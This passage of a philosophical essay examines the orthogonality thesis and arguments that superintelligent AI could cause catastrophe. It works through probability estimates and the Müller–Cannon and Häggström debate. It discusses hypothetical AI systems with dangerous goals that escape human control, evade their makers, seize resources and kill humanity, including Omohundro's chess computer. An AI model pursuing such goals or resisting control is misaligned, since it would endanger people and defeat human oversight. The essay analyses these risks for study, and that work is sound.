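| 0.001 | 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00025 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24 | 1 in 4 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The some-goal premise is consistent with all three rows, even though the highest result is 950 times the lowest. It would also be consistent with a row whose middle factor is zero. Choosing between the rows requires evidence about how developers train AI systems and what goals result, which is the subject of the likelihood premise.

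Catastrophe is not likely in any of the rows. Even if dangerous goals were certain, the product would be only 0.25. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so catastrophe is likely only if every factor is above 0.5. For catastrophe to be nearly certain, with a probability of at least 0.95, every factor must be at least 0.95, and if the three are equal, each must be about 0.983. At that level the claims about capability and success need as much support as the claim about goals, so an advocate who defends only the claim about goals leaves two of the three claims unsupported.

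The middle factor also depends on how many systems people build. If they build a thousand, each with an independent 0.001 chance of having a dangerous goal, the probability that at least one has such a goal is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. If the thousand systems are copies of a single one, they share its goal and the probability stays at 0.001. So someone who thinks any given system will probably be safe may still have to accept a high middle factor.

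### If losing control is not certain

Müller and Cannon's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and "would be out of human control". In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that few people who worry about AI believe this. The commenter said that nearly all of them believe AI *could* be out of control, and that a more pessimistic group, including the commenter, thinks the probability of this is unacceptably high. One of the two philosophers replied that they had meant "definitely", but conceded that the argument might not require that, in which case it "has a different shape".

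The change affects even the conclusion that catastrophe is possible. If every superintelligence would be out of control, then any possible superintelligence with a dangerous goal would be out of control too. If a superintelligence merely could be out of control, this no longer follows, because dangerous goals and loss of control could each be possible without being possible together. For example, people might lose control only of systems with harmless goals, having kept a much tighter hold on the others. The weaker control premise therefore needs a stronger goal premise, that a single system could be capable, have dangerous goals and be beyond control.

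Most people who accept the some-goal premise would probably accept this small addition, because a system that wants something its makers would prevent has a reason to evade them.

The probabilistic conclusions are more sensitive to the other premises, and they require a higher probability of dangerous goals as control becomes less likely to fail. Suppose that a 1% probability of catastrophe is enough to justify precautions, that the chance of sufficiently capable AI is 0.5, and that a dangerous system beyond control has a 0.5 chance of succeeding. If control is certain to fail, the probability of dangerous goals must be at least 0.04. If control has a 0.2 chance of failing, that probability must be at least 0.2. If control has only a 0.02 chance of failing, the required probability would be 2, which is impossible, so no premise about goals could support the conclusion.

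An agent's goals may also affect whether it escapes control. Imagine a thousand capable systems, of which a hundred have dangerous goals. Half of the dangerous ones escape because they try to, but only one in twenty of the other nine hundred do. That makes 50 dangerous escapes and 45 harmless ones, so about 53% of the systems beyond control have dangerous goals, compared with 10% of all the systems. The bias could also run the other way, if developers gave freedom only to systems they had tested thoroughly. If control were certain to fail, the figure would be 10%. With the weaker control premise, evidence about the goals of AI systems in general is not quite enough, because the middle factor concerns only the systems beyond control.

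### Whether high stakes make a small probability enough

A defender of the catastrophe argument may reply that the probability need not be large when so much is at stake. Müller and Cannon partly agree. They write that discussing the singularity is justified even for someone who thinks it very improbable, and they conclude that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because of the size of the possible loss. But discussion requires little sacrifice, and it is harder to say what would justify a precaution that requires much more, such as delaying a useful technology.

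The usual way to weigh stakes against probabilities is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that certainly saves one life with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so it is the better choice by this rule. By the same arithmetic, a 0.00025 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of two million lives. Even the probability in the lowest row of the table above can therefore be a reason for expensive precautions when the stakes are high.

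High stakes can't justify precaution if the probability of catastrophe is zero, since zero multiplied by any loss is zero, and the some-goal premise is compatible with a probability of zero. The precautionary reply lowers the probability that the likelihood premise has to establish, but a claim that catastrophe is possible still doesn't establish that probability.

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments about nanotechnology that rest on a bare possibility, which he calls mere possibility arguments. They have the form "A can lead to B; B should not happen; so A should not happen". Hansson does not think they always fail. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to tell him that it might be loaded, even with no reason to believe that it is. But the visitor loses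 nothing by putting the pistol down, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean losing whatever good it might do.

Hansson objects to mere possibility arguments because one can construct an unlimited number of them. Almost any action, for example, could start a quarrel that ends in a war. He proposes two tests. The first is whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. The second is whether not taking the action could just as plausibly lead to something equally bad.

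An argument against AI based only on possible goals fails both tests. The any-goal premise implies that a superintelligence could protect humanity from pandemics as well as destroy it. Either building AI or not building it could therefore lead to a catastrophe. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give a similar answer to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. They argue that one may discount the tiny probability of the reward when there are many other, symmetric possibilities. A defender can break the symmetry by showing that dangerous goals are more probable than protective ones, or that a catastrophe is more probable with AI than without it. But this requires evidence about probabilities, which the precautionary reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

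"Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis 2023) suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging should not apply to risks of one in a million or more. Societies routinely guard against risks in this range. Pilots repeatedly practise for engine failure, although an airliner's engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours, and astronomers search for large asteroids, although the chance of a "planet killer" striking Earth is only about one in a million to one in ten million per century. If the other two factors are 0.5, a middle factor of just 0.000004 brings the probability of an AI catastrophe to one in a million. A critic who thinks dangerous goals are improbable, but not absurdly so, therefore has no grounds for comparing the catastrophe argument to a mugging. Lewis also says that a risk a thousand times smaller is, other things equal, a thousand times less pressing, so a one-in-a-million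 risk deserves some attention but not necessarily top priority.

Any fixed cut-off has problems. Lewis points out that one can divide a sensible policy into steps that each fall below it. Looking both ways before crossing a road prevents very little harm on any one occasion, but a great deal over a lifetime. But having no cut-off leads to strange results. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a devil offers a dying person ten happy years with probability 0.999, then ten times as many for a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three defects: it gives up any sure thing for a tiny chance of enormous gain, permits passing up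 an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or denies that "better than" is transitive.

Precautionary principles, which call for guarding against grave threats before the evidence is complete, face the same difficulty. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* observes that a principle with no proviso for small risks could let the slightest increase in catastrophic risk outweigh any benefit. It then proves that two natural kinds of proviso each violate a condition that a good rule should meet. This does not refute the precautionary reply when the probability is something like 1 in 40, but it counts heavily against the reply when we know only that the catastrophe is possible.

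Thornley (2026) argues that whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the probability that it will avert the catastrophe, which can be minute even when catastrophe is likely. He thinks this probability is not negligible for people working on AI safety, since the field is still fluid and a few accessible people make the main decisions. A precaution that cuts the middle factor in the product from 0.1 to 0.099 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.00025, and that reduction, rather than the whole 0.025, has to justify the precaution.

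## Judging whether the weak premise is trivial

The some-goal premise supports only the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible, and critics often dismiss such a weak premise as trivial. They may mean that it is true by definition, that it is too obvious to need an argument, or that it is irrelevant to how likely a catastrophe is. A claim can be trivial in one of these senses but not another. For example, it is obvious that some dogs bite, but it isn't true by definition. A parent who assumed that all dogs are friendly would need to be told this, even though knowing it would barely help them estimate how likely the neighbour's dog is to bite.

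### Belrose and Bush's trilemma

In the recorded discussion *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), the AI researcher Nora Belrose and Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher, argue that the orthogonality thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it. They consider it trivial if it means only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. They reject it as a claim about how probable the combinations are, because developers don't choose goals at random and any training method makes some goals more likely than others.

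The charge of unintelligibility best fits readings that claim more than logical possibility but do not state a probability, such as "intelligence and goals are independent". Bostrom's image of two axes suggests this reading. Sasha Cooper points out in *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* that goals have no natural order, so it is unclear what a position on the goal axis would represent. To draw the graph, one would first have to rank goals by some chosen standard, such as how good each is for humanity.

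These reasons do not show that the some-goal premise is false or unintelligible. It does not state a probability or place goals on an axis, and its meaning is clear enough once one specifies the kind of possibility. The remaining objection is that it is trivial.

Belrose disputes that the thesis is trivial, writing in the comments on the discussion that the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make it trivially true are "bad, unhelpful". Those definitions suggest a general planning engine that accepts any goal. In Belrose's view, intelligence depends heavily on knowledge and skills, which are not neutral between goals. Some goals are much harder to instil than others because the relevant training data are scarce.

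One commenter replied that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from a simulation of the game, without any existing data. Another distinguished how competently an AI pursues a goal from whether it pursues the goal at all. But even if Belrose is right about training data, the objection undermines the some-goal premise only if data are lacking for every dangerous goal. That seems unlikely, since human writing describes many people who sought power over others.

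### Is it true by definition?

The premise does not follow from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means, even though that definition does not mention ends. A sprinter is by definition someone who runs short distances fast. This definition does not mention weight, but no sprinter could weigh 300 kilograms, because a body that heavy can't run fast. Similarly, Bostrom's definition does not rule out the possibility that a mind good enough at planning to overpower humanity would need some feature that also made it kind.

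Yudkowsky agrees that the thesis could have turned out false. He writes on Arbital that he means it to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". He says it would count against the thesis if agents found it especially hard to keep pursuing any goal other than being nice to all sapient life, or to design successors that shared such a goal, even if those agents could easily work out how to make paperclips.

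The usual argument for the premise also has a step that could fail. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starts with a mind that could make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes for pay, much like the example of aliens who pay for paperclips. It concludes that another mind is possible in which the same calculations control behaviour directly, without payment. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how minds can be built and does not follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

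Armstrong's mistake shows the danger of treating such claims as trivial. Armstrong wrote that the thesis "seems trivially true" of agents with unlimited computing power, because a theoretical design called AIXI works with any goal it is given. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI and its variant AIXI-tl can pursue only goals about their own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Armstrong accepted the correction. The some-goal premise may survive it, because an agent that cared only about its reward signal could still have reason to stop people from interfering with it, but an argument for a truly trivial claim would not have needed correcting.

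### Is it too obvious to need an argument?

Some defenders agree that the premise is obvious. One, replying to Belrose, said that the thesis is meant to be obvious, but preferred "extremely obvious from my perspective" to "trivial" because some people disagree with it.

Armstrong wrote his paper for such people. He describes its target as the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. He was writing mainly for philosophers, not AI programmers, and would count the paper a success if people who hold this view had to argue for it instead of assuming it. *Orthogonality* similarly answers the intuition that a superintelligence would be stupid to pursue something people find pointless and would choose a better goal.

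According to the LessWrong post *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, Yudkowsky once held a view of this kind. He used to run an organisation for creating artificial general intelligence, and he argued that a superintelligence would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. The post says he changed his mind because of his later reasoning about orthogonality and related topics.

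Commenters on the post doubted that the old argument conflicted with orthogonality. The argument held that a superintelligence would help with almost any ultimate goal, including joy, truth and freedom, and it did not rule out that the meaning of life was to make paperclips. The post's author replied that this was the flaw, because replacing "achieve the meaning of life" with "convert the world into paperclips" leaves the reasoning just as valid but makes the conclusion absurd. The commenters may be right about the logic, but the case suggests that a person can think hard about superintelligence and still rely on the undefended assumption that its goals will be good.

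The Arbital article reports that its writers know of nobody who has seriously studied the question, knows the more advanced arguments, and thinks sufficiently capable AI would automatically adopt human-friendly final goals. This fits Armstrong's purpose, since a claim can be obvious to people who know the arguments and new to others.

Cooper also distinguishes the claim that we know of no proof or physical law that ties intelligence closely to motivation from the claim that no such law exists. Cooper thinks the first claim is too trivial to need an argument but the second is not, because any particular law of physics would have looked wildly improbable if someone had guessed it long before its discovery.

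Armstrong's fallback position, the Bayesian orthogonality thesis, is a claim about our knowledge. It holds that, as far as we know now, if we could build superintelligent AI at all, we could build it with more or less any goal. He expected this thesis to narrow as people learned how AI systems would work, and to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first ones. By then, he thought, the AIs would most likely be expected to have particular goals, either the ones their designers wanted or specific mistakes. The some-goal premise is a claim about the world, so ignorance alone can't establish it. A defender has to give a positive reason to think that a capable agent with a dangerous goal is possible.

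### Defending a weak claim and using a strong one

Cooper's main complaint is that advocates of AI safety use what philosophers call a motte-and-bailey argument. The name comes from a type of castle whose occupants lived in an open courtyard, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. In the same way, a person might use an ambitious claim until someone challenges it, then defend only a modest one. Cooper identifies three claims:

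- **The motte:** Almost any set of motivations could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- **The inner bailey:** There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't be.
- **The outer bailey:** There is almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, so aligned AI is extremely unlikely.

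Cooper considers the inner bailey plausible but argues that it needs its own evidence. The word "orthogonal" makes the confusion worse, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests the outer bailey.

Cooper ran two small polls to find out how people understood the orthogonality thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said it implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. But someone pointed out that they might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to the weak reading. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. Cooper presumes that an early comment calling the claim of no statistical relationship "clearly false" discouraged people from choosing it. Cooper guesses that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists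 who know the thesis give it the strong reading.

These polls are too small to show how common the strong reading is. Cooper's published examples are better evidence that it exists. One paper on resilient foods describes an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom in support. But a motte-and-bailey argument requires the same people to make the strong claim and then retreat to the weak one. The polls and examples show only that people attach different claims to the same name. Cooper doesn't think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone.

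Belrose makes the more specific accusation that Bostrom, on the most straightforward reading of two chapters of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), infers probability from possibility. Bostrom does move quickly from one to the other, but he does not rely on possibility alone. He first uses orthogonality to warn readers not to "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence. He then says that one that wants something as simple as digits of pi would be "technically a lot easier" to build, and suggests that, without special effort, the first superintelligence may be like this. The claim about ease may well be wrong about systems trained on human writing, but it is a separate reason to expect simple goals.

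Critics can also take the weak claim out of context. One objected that Yudkowsky's case from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid progress shows only that AI might be misaligned, not that alignment is hard. The critic argued that cars could in principle have any goals too, and that this has almost no bearing on the goals they will actually have. Another reader pointed out that in the next sentence, which the critic hadn't seen, Yudkowsky introduces "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult.

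### What a trivial premise can do

An argument may need a premise that everybody believes. Many everyday arguments are enthymemes, which leave a premise unstated. "This milk is a month old, so don't drink it" leaves out the premise that old milk spoils. "People will build an AI that can kill everyone and that nobody can control, so AI could kill everyone" is also an enthymeme. A reader could accept the first part and still deny the conclusion, because they think a system that intelligent would never have a dangerous goal. The some-goal premise fills this gap, provided that no system that capable could be controlled. Stating the premise doesn't make the conclusion more likely, but it lets readers see what they would have to deny.

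The premise also counts against the inference "this system is highly intelligent, so it is safe". That inference depends on the unstated premise that no sufficiently capable agent could have a dangerous goal, which the some-goal premise contradicts. A person who accepts the some-goal premise can still say that a highly intelligent system will *probably* be safe.

Armstrong also puts the burden of proof on people who deny the premise. He argues that anyone who denies that an efficient real-world agent could have a certain goal must believe that a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. They must also believe that no pattern of training rewards and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims" and treats the thesis as established in theory until somebody defends them.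 It is fair to demand that defense from people who say that intelligence guarantees safety, but not from people who say that dangerous systems are possible but unlikely, because they need not believe any of these claims.

For the same reason, the premise can't raise a reader's probability of dangerous goals if she never thought that intelligence guaranteed safety. Let g be her probability that high capability guarantees harmless goals, and let d be her probability that the systems people build will have dangerous goals, given that there is no such guarantee. Her overall probability of dangerous goals is then (1 − g) × d. Accepting the some-goal premise reduces g to zero, so her new probability is d.

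| Reader | g | d | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is certain of the guarantee | 1 | Undecided | 0 | Whatever she decides d is |
| Ben never believed in it | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Carla thinks it as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The premise removes Anna's reason for assigning zero but doesn't tell her what probability to assign instead. She might look at how developers train AI and settle on 30%, or on one in a million. Ben learns nothing new, because he already assumed that a capable system could have a dangerous goal and gave it only 5% because he expects developers to avoid it. Carla also starts at 5%, but her probability doubles because part of her confidence came from the guarantee. Whether the premise matters to someone therefore depends on why they aren't more worried, not just on how worried they are.

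The any-goal premise could even make some readers less worried, such as those who had believed that every capable AI would turn against its makers. One commenter on *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* observed that the premise could be a reason to press ahead, because if AI can have any goal, people "just" need to build one that will improve the world.

### A test for triviality

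A reader can judge whether the premise is trivial in a particular argument by naming a person or theory that denies it as stated, then checking whether the conclusion still follows without it.

The words "as stated" matter because many apparent opponents deny a different claim. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon argues that Bostrom's own exceptions, for goals that are too complex or that undermine themselves, strictly defeat the thesis. Cannon notes that Bostrom called such constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word in his 2014 book. This objection applies to the claim about almost any goal. Cannon also says that the goals of intelligent beings may vary far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests, and that missing this could be dangerous.

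*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) rejects what it calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, that a truly intelligent agent considers the people it affects and avoids irreversible losses because these things bear on its ability to achieve any goal. But a paperclip maximiser would also consider the people it affects, if only because they might switch it off. The thesis contradicts the some-goal premise only if intelligent agents must also care about people for their own sake, or if harming people never serves the agents' goals.

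Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, seems a better candidate. He argues that orthogonality does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and use those values to focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would face the frame problem, with more possibilities to consider than any physical computer could evaluate. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser could not become very capable. But Heylighen also holds that evolution gave living things their own drive to survive, grow and reproduce. An artificial system with the same drive might be capable and dangerous, and his argument about language models doesn't rule that out. He may therefore reject the orthogonality thesis without contradicting the some-goal premise.

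A commenter on Armstrong's paper came closer to denying the some-goal premise, suggesting that AI systems might be unable to improve themselves beyond a certain level without a kind of philosophical ability, and that this ability might reliably lead them all to the same goal. This contradicts the premise if the shared goal is harmless and no system below that level could cause a catastrophe. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough to rule the idea out or to call it likely. Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, deny the premise more directly. So the premise has opponents, though fewer than the orthogonality thesis has.

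Whether the argument needs the some-goal premise depends on its conclusion. An argument that catastrophe is possible fails without the premise if no other premise concerns goals, because someone who believes that intelligence guarantees good goals can accept everything else and still reject the conclusion. An argument that catastrophe is likely doesn't need the premise stated separately, because the likelihood premise already implies it. Cooper's advice to mention the orthogonality thesis sparingly, if at all, is therefore sound for the argument that catastrophe is likely, but a writer arguing that catastrophe is possible relies on the some-goal premise even if they leave it out.

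## Keeping one meaning of intelligence throughout the argument

An argument can have true premises and still fail because a word changes meaning partway through. "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" fails because "light" refers to weight the first time and to colour the second. Müller and Cannon think the catastrophe argument has this fault. They accept both of its premises, as long as each uses "intelligence" in the right sense, but they think the two premises need different senses.

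### Two premises and two kinds of intelligence

They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The singularity claim seems to be about general intelligence, which is human-like cognitive ability across all domains. People who expect AI to escape control usually imagine something like a human mind, only much better. The orthogonality thesis seems instead to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to given goals. Müller and Cannon connect this notion with classical decision theory, in which a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value according to its utility function, whether or not that function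 is a good one.

With labels for the two senses, the argument becomes:

1. AI with *general* superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So AI with general and instrumental superintelligence poses an existential risk for humanity.

Both premises may now be true, but the conclusion no longer follows, even though general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. General intelligence might also include some further ability that rules out monstrous goals. Similarly, a person can type at any speed without knowing any French, but a translator of French novels, who has to type, must also know French.

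To be valid, the argument has to use one sense throughout. Müller and Cannon try each in turn and conclude that neither works.

### General intelligence brings reflection

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the doubtful one. People can reflect on their goals, often when two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more, and sometimes on ethical grounds. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. Many accounts of moral responsibility require that a person can respond to reasons for and against an action, including moral reasons. Müller and Cannon expect an intellect far beyond the human level to have this ability too.

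Müller and Cannon consider four ways a defender might resist: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect but never revise their goals, or might revise their goals but not act on the new ones. They answer all four by observing that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

### Instrumental intelligence stays on the board

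If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is the doubtful one. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already have superhuman instrumental skill, and they don't threaten anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon ask how such a program could ever go beyond its frame, the range of things it treats as relevant.

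Müller and Cannon discuss a scenario from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer has the goal of maximising its chess performance. It works out that computing power, electricity and its own survival would all help. It might go on to study its opponents' psychology, and even conclude that killing all humans is the safest course. But this computer is dangerous only because it thinks about more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon compare this ability to think beyond the game with that of an adult playing chess with a child. The adult may remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win, or she may feel obliged to stop playing because something more important has come up.

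Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order and stay alive, but the order defines his problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would need the general's kind of intelligence to endanger humanity, and they see no reason why such an AI could not reflect on its goals.

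The example of the general may not show this. She decides which battles to fight by asking what will win the war, and she need never ask whether the war is just. Many real generals have been brilliant at working out how to win a war and uninterested in whether it was just. Considering the whole war instead of a single battle changes her instrumental goals but not her final goal.

Müller and Cannon's last illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with instrumental superintelligence. They list four thoughts that the catastrophe argument needs it to have:

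- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances of achieving its goals.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

They then list ten thoughts that the system supposedly could not have under the argument. These include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that some things are more important than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant would stop short of realising that reflecting on its goals is relevant. The line between the two lists seems arbitrary to them.

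Even if all this is right, their conclusion does not rule out a catastrophe. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. They deny only that the damage would come from general superintelligence or a singularity.

### Häggström's four cases

Häggström defends the argument by going through the four possibilities one at a time, using the paperclip maximiser as his example.

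He rejects the possibility that a superintelligent agent would be unable to reflect on its goals. Humans can do this, so by definition a superintelligence could too. He also rejects the possibility that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. A machine that announced that it was now committed to preserving ecosystems but kept turning forests into paperclips would still have the goal of making paperclips.

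Häggström is less sure whether a superintelligence that could reflect on its goals would actually do so. It would certainly think hard about its instrumental goals, since choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent, but it is unclear how often it would reconsider its final goal. People seem to benefit from stepping back to consider their lives, and they do it more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it more still. Häggström admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the answer may depend on how people design the system.

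His defence therefore rests mainly on the remaining possibility, that the agent would reflect on its goal but not revise it. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider switching to ecosystem preservation. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its present goal will nearly always be better.

Häggström describes an exceptional case in which an agent would change its final goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström therefore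 thinks that an agent can change its final goal, but that its reason for doing so comes from the old goal.

He also rejects the distinction between two kinds of intelligence. All the reasoning in his examples serves the paperclip goal, even the reasoning that leads the machine to give up that goal. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. If he is right, "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises.

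This may settle the labeling question without answering the objection, because an ability can serve a person's goals and also change them. A salesman might learn to see things from his customers' point of view because it helps him sell, and then find that he no longer wants to cheat them. Müller and Cannon could agree that the ability to reflect is instrumental, since agents often find it useful, and still suspect that an agent who reflected on a monstrous goal would give it up.

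### Considering a thought and believing it

Häggström has a separate answer to the AlphaGo+++ example. He distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to an agent. The agent may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but it could not conclude that it is, because the claim is false and intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. Some thoughts are therefore less accessible, in the second sense, to more intelligent agents.

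He applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, it has zero utility, so the agent correctly rejects the thought.

That works only for thoughts that depend on a standard of value. Stabbing people hurts them whatever standard anyone holds, and a machine that has to predict how people behave needs that fact. Häggström deals with factual claims differently. Suppose "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments. The Go program could then conclude that killing everyone has negative utility and carry on, because following the Ten Commandments isn't part of its goal.

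So the line between the two lists is not arbitrary for this agent, because every thought on the short list bears on its chances of winning or of achieving its goals. A burglar watching a house notices the dog, the alarm and the dates of the family's holiday. He also knows that the family will be upset, so that thought is accessible to him, but it doesn't change his plan.

This explanation assumes that an agent's final goal determines which thoughts motivate it, and that its thoughts never change that goal. Müller and Cannon doubt this. Häggström recalls that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He now concedes that this answer is a little circular, since it would fail if objective moral truths could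 motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent.

### Moral understanding and moral motivation

Dung separates what an agent understands from what it wants. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it morally ought to do, yet not care about the answer. The orthogonality thesis allows moral reasoning to improve with intelligence, as other abilities do. Müller and Cannon say that the thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. If Dung is right, they have misread it, because the thesis is about which goals an agent has, and an agent can be very good at questioning a goal and still keep it.

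Müller and Cannon consider an AI that knows its goals are wrong but has no motivation to change them. They question whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and whether an AI with no motivation would be dangerous. The second doubt does not apply to the AI in Dung's example, which lacks only *moral* motivation and badly wants to make paperclips. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about the first question, and Dung's reply depends on the answer.

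Dung has a harder time answering an argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that the capacities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common root. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If Railton is right, engineers could not easily remove the moral capacity without damaging the system's general problem-solving. Dung gives the same reply, that an ability is not a motive. But "responding" to another person's pain could mean noticing it or being moved by it. If the common root produces agents that are moved, Dung's reply does not answer Railton's argument.

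As Dung reads him, however, Railton claims only that moral abilities would develop by default, which makes an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. This would matter a great deal to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, but it does not refute the some-goal premise.

### People who change their minds

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people seem to revise even their deepest goals. A defender of the catastrophe argument has to explain why a superintelligence would be different.

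Häggström suggests that people are flexible about their final goals because they don't know what those goals are, or whether they have any. They try one after another and are easily influenced. The paperclip maximiser has no such uncertainty about its goal. Its nearest human equivalent, he thinks, is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Bostrom similarly suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

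Dung offers two other explanations. Humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. Or humans and AI systems may differ, because the processes that fix an AI's final goals are independent of its reasoning.

None of these explanations is fully convincing. The biological one leaves out much of what people want for its own sake, such as their children's happiness. The explanation from confusion is hard to test, because one can redescribe any change of final goal as the discovery of a deeper goal that was already there. It also assumes that an AI would know its own goals clearly. This is reasonable for a machine with an explicit utility function in its code, but many AI systems don't have one. Dung's second explanation seems the most promising, though it depends on how people build the systems.

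Some philosophers think AI could be much more like us. Totschnig (2019) argues that an artificial agent could be autonomous in the philosophical sense, which rules out having a predetermined and unchangeable goal. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) contrasts this with the usual meaning of autonomy in robotics, where a machine operates without human guidance but is assumed to have a fixed goal. The Ethics Blog (2022) replies that Totschnig is projecting images of ourselves onto AI. Even if Totschnig is right, he argues only that an AI could be autonomous in this sense, which would not show that every powerful AI must be.

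### Replacing intelligence with capability

One way to avoid a dispute about a word is to stop using it. The argument can refer instead to capability sufficient to overpower humanity:

1. People may build an AI that is capable enough to overpower humanity and beyond their control.
2. An AI like that could have a dangerous final goal.
3. So AI could cause a catastrophe.

Both premises are now about the same thing, and the argument is valid whatever "intelligence" means. The some-goal premise already has this form because it does not mention intelligence.

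Several defenders of orthogonality define intelligence in similar ways. Armstrong prefers the term "efficiency" and places no requirements on an agent's inner process. Bostrom sets aside a richer notion of rationality on which some preferences are irrational in themselves. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose future agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning. Bostrom warns that a system can fail tests of this kind and still be very powerful.

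Yudkowsky makes the point most directly in the Arbital article. If an agent can build Dyson spheres, which are vast structures that capture a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether philosophers call the agent intelligent or its goals reasonable. Defining "intelligence" to exclude paperclip maximisers would not change what a paperclip maximiser can do.

This disposes of the charge that the argument changes the meaning of a word. But the tension that Müller and Cannon noticed does not go away, because they can restate it as a reason to doubt the second premise:

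- An agent can overpower humanity only if it can widen its frame.
- An agent that can widen its frame can reflect on its final goals.
- An agent that can reflect on its final goals will end up with safe ones.

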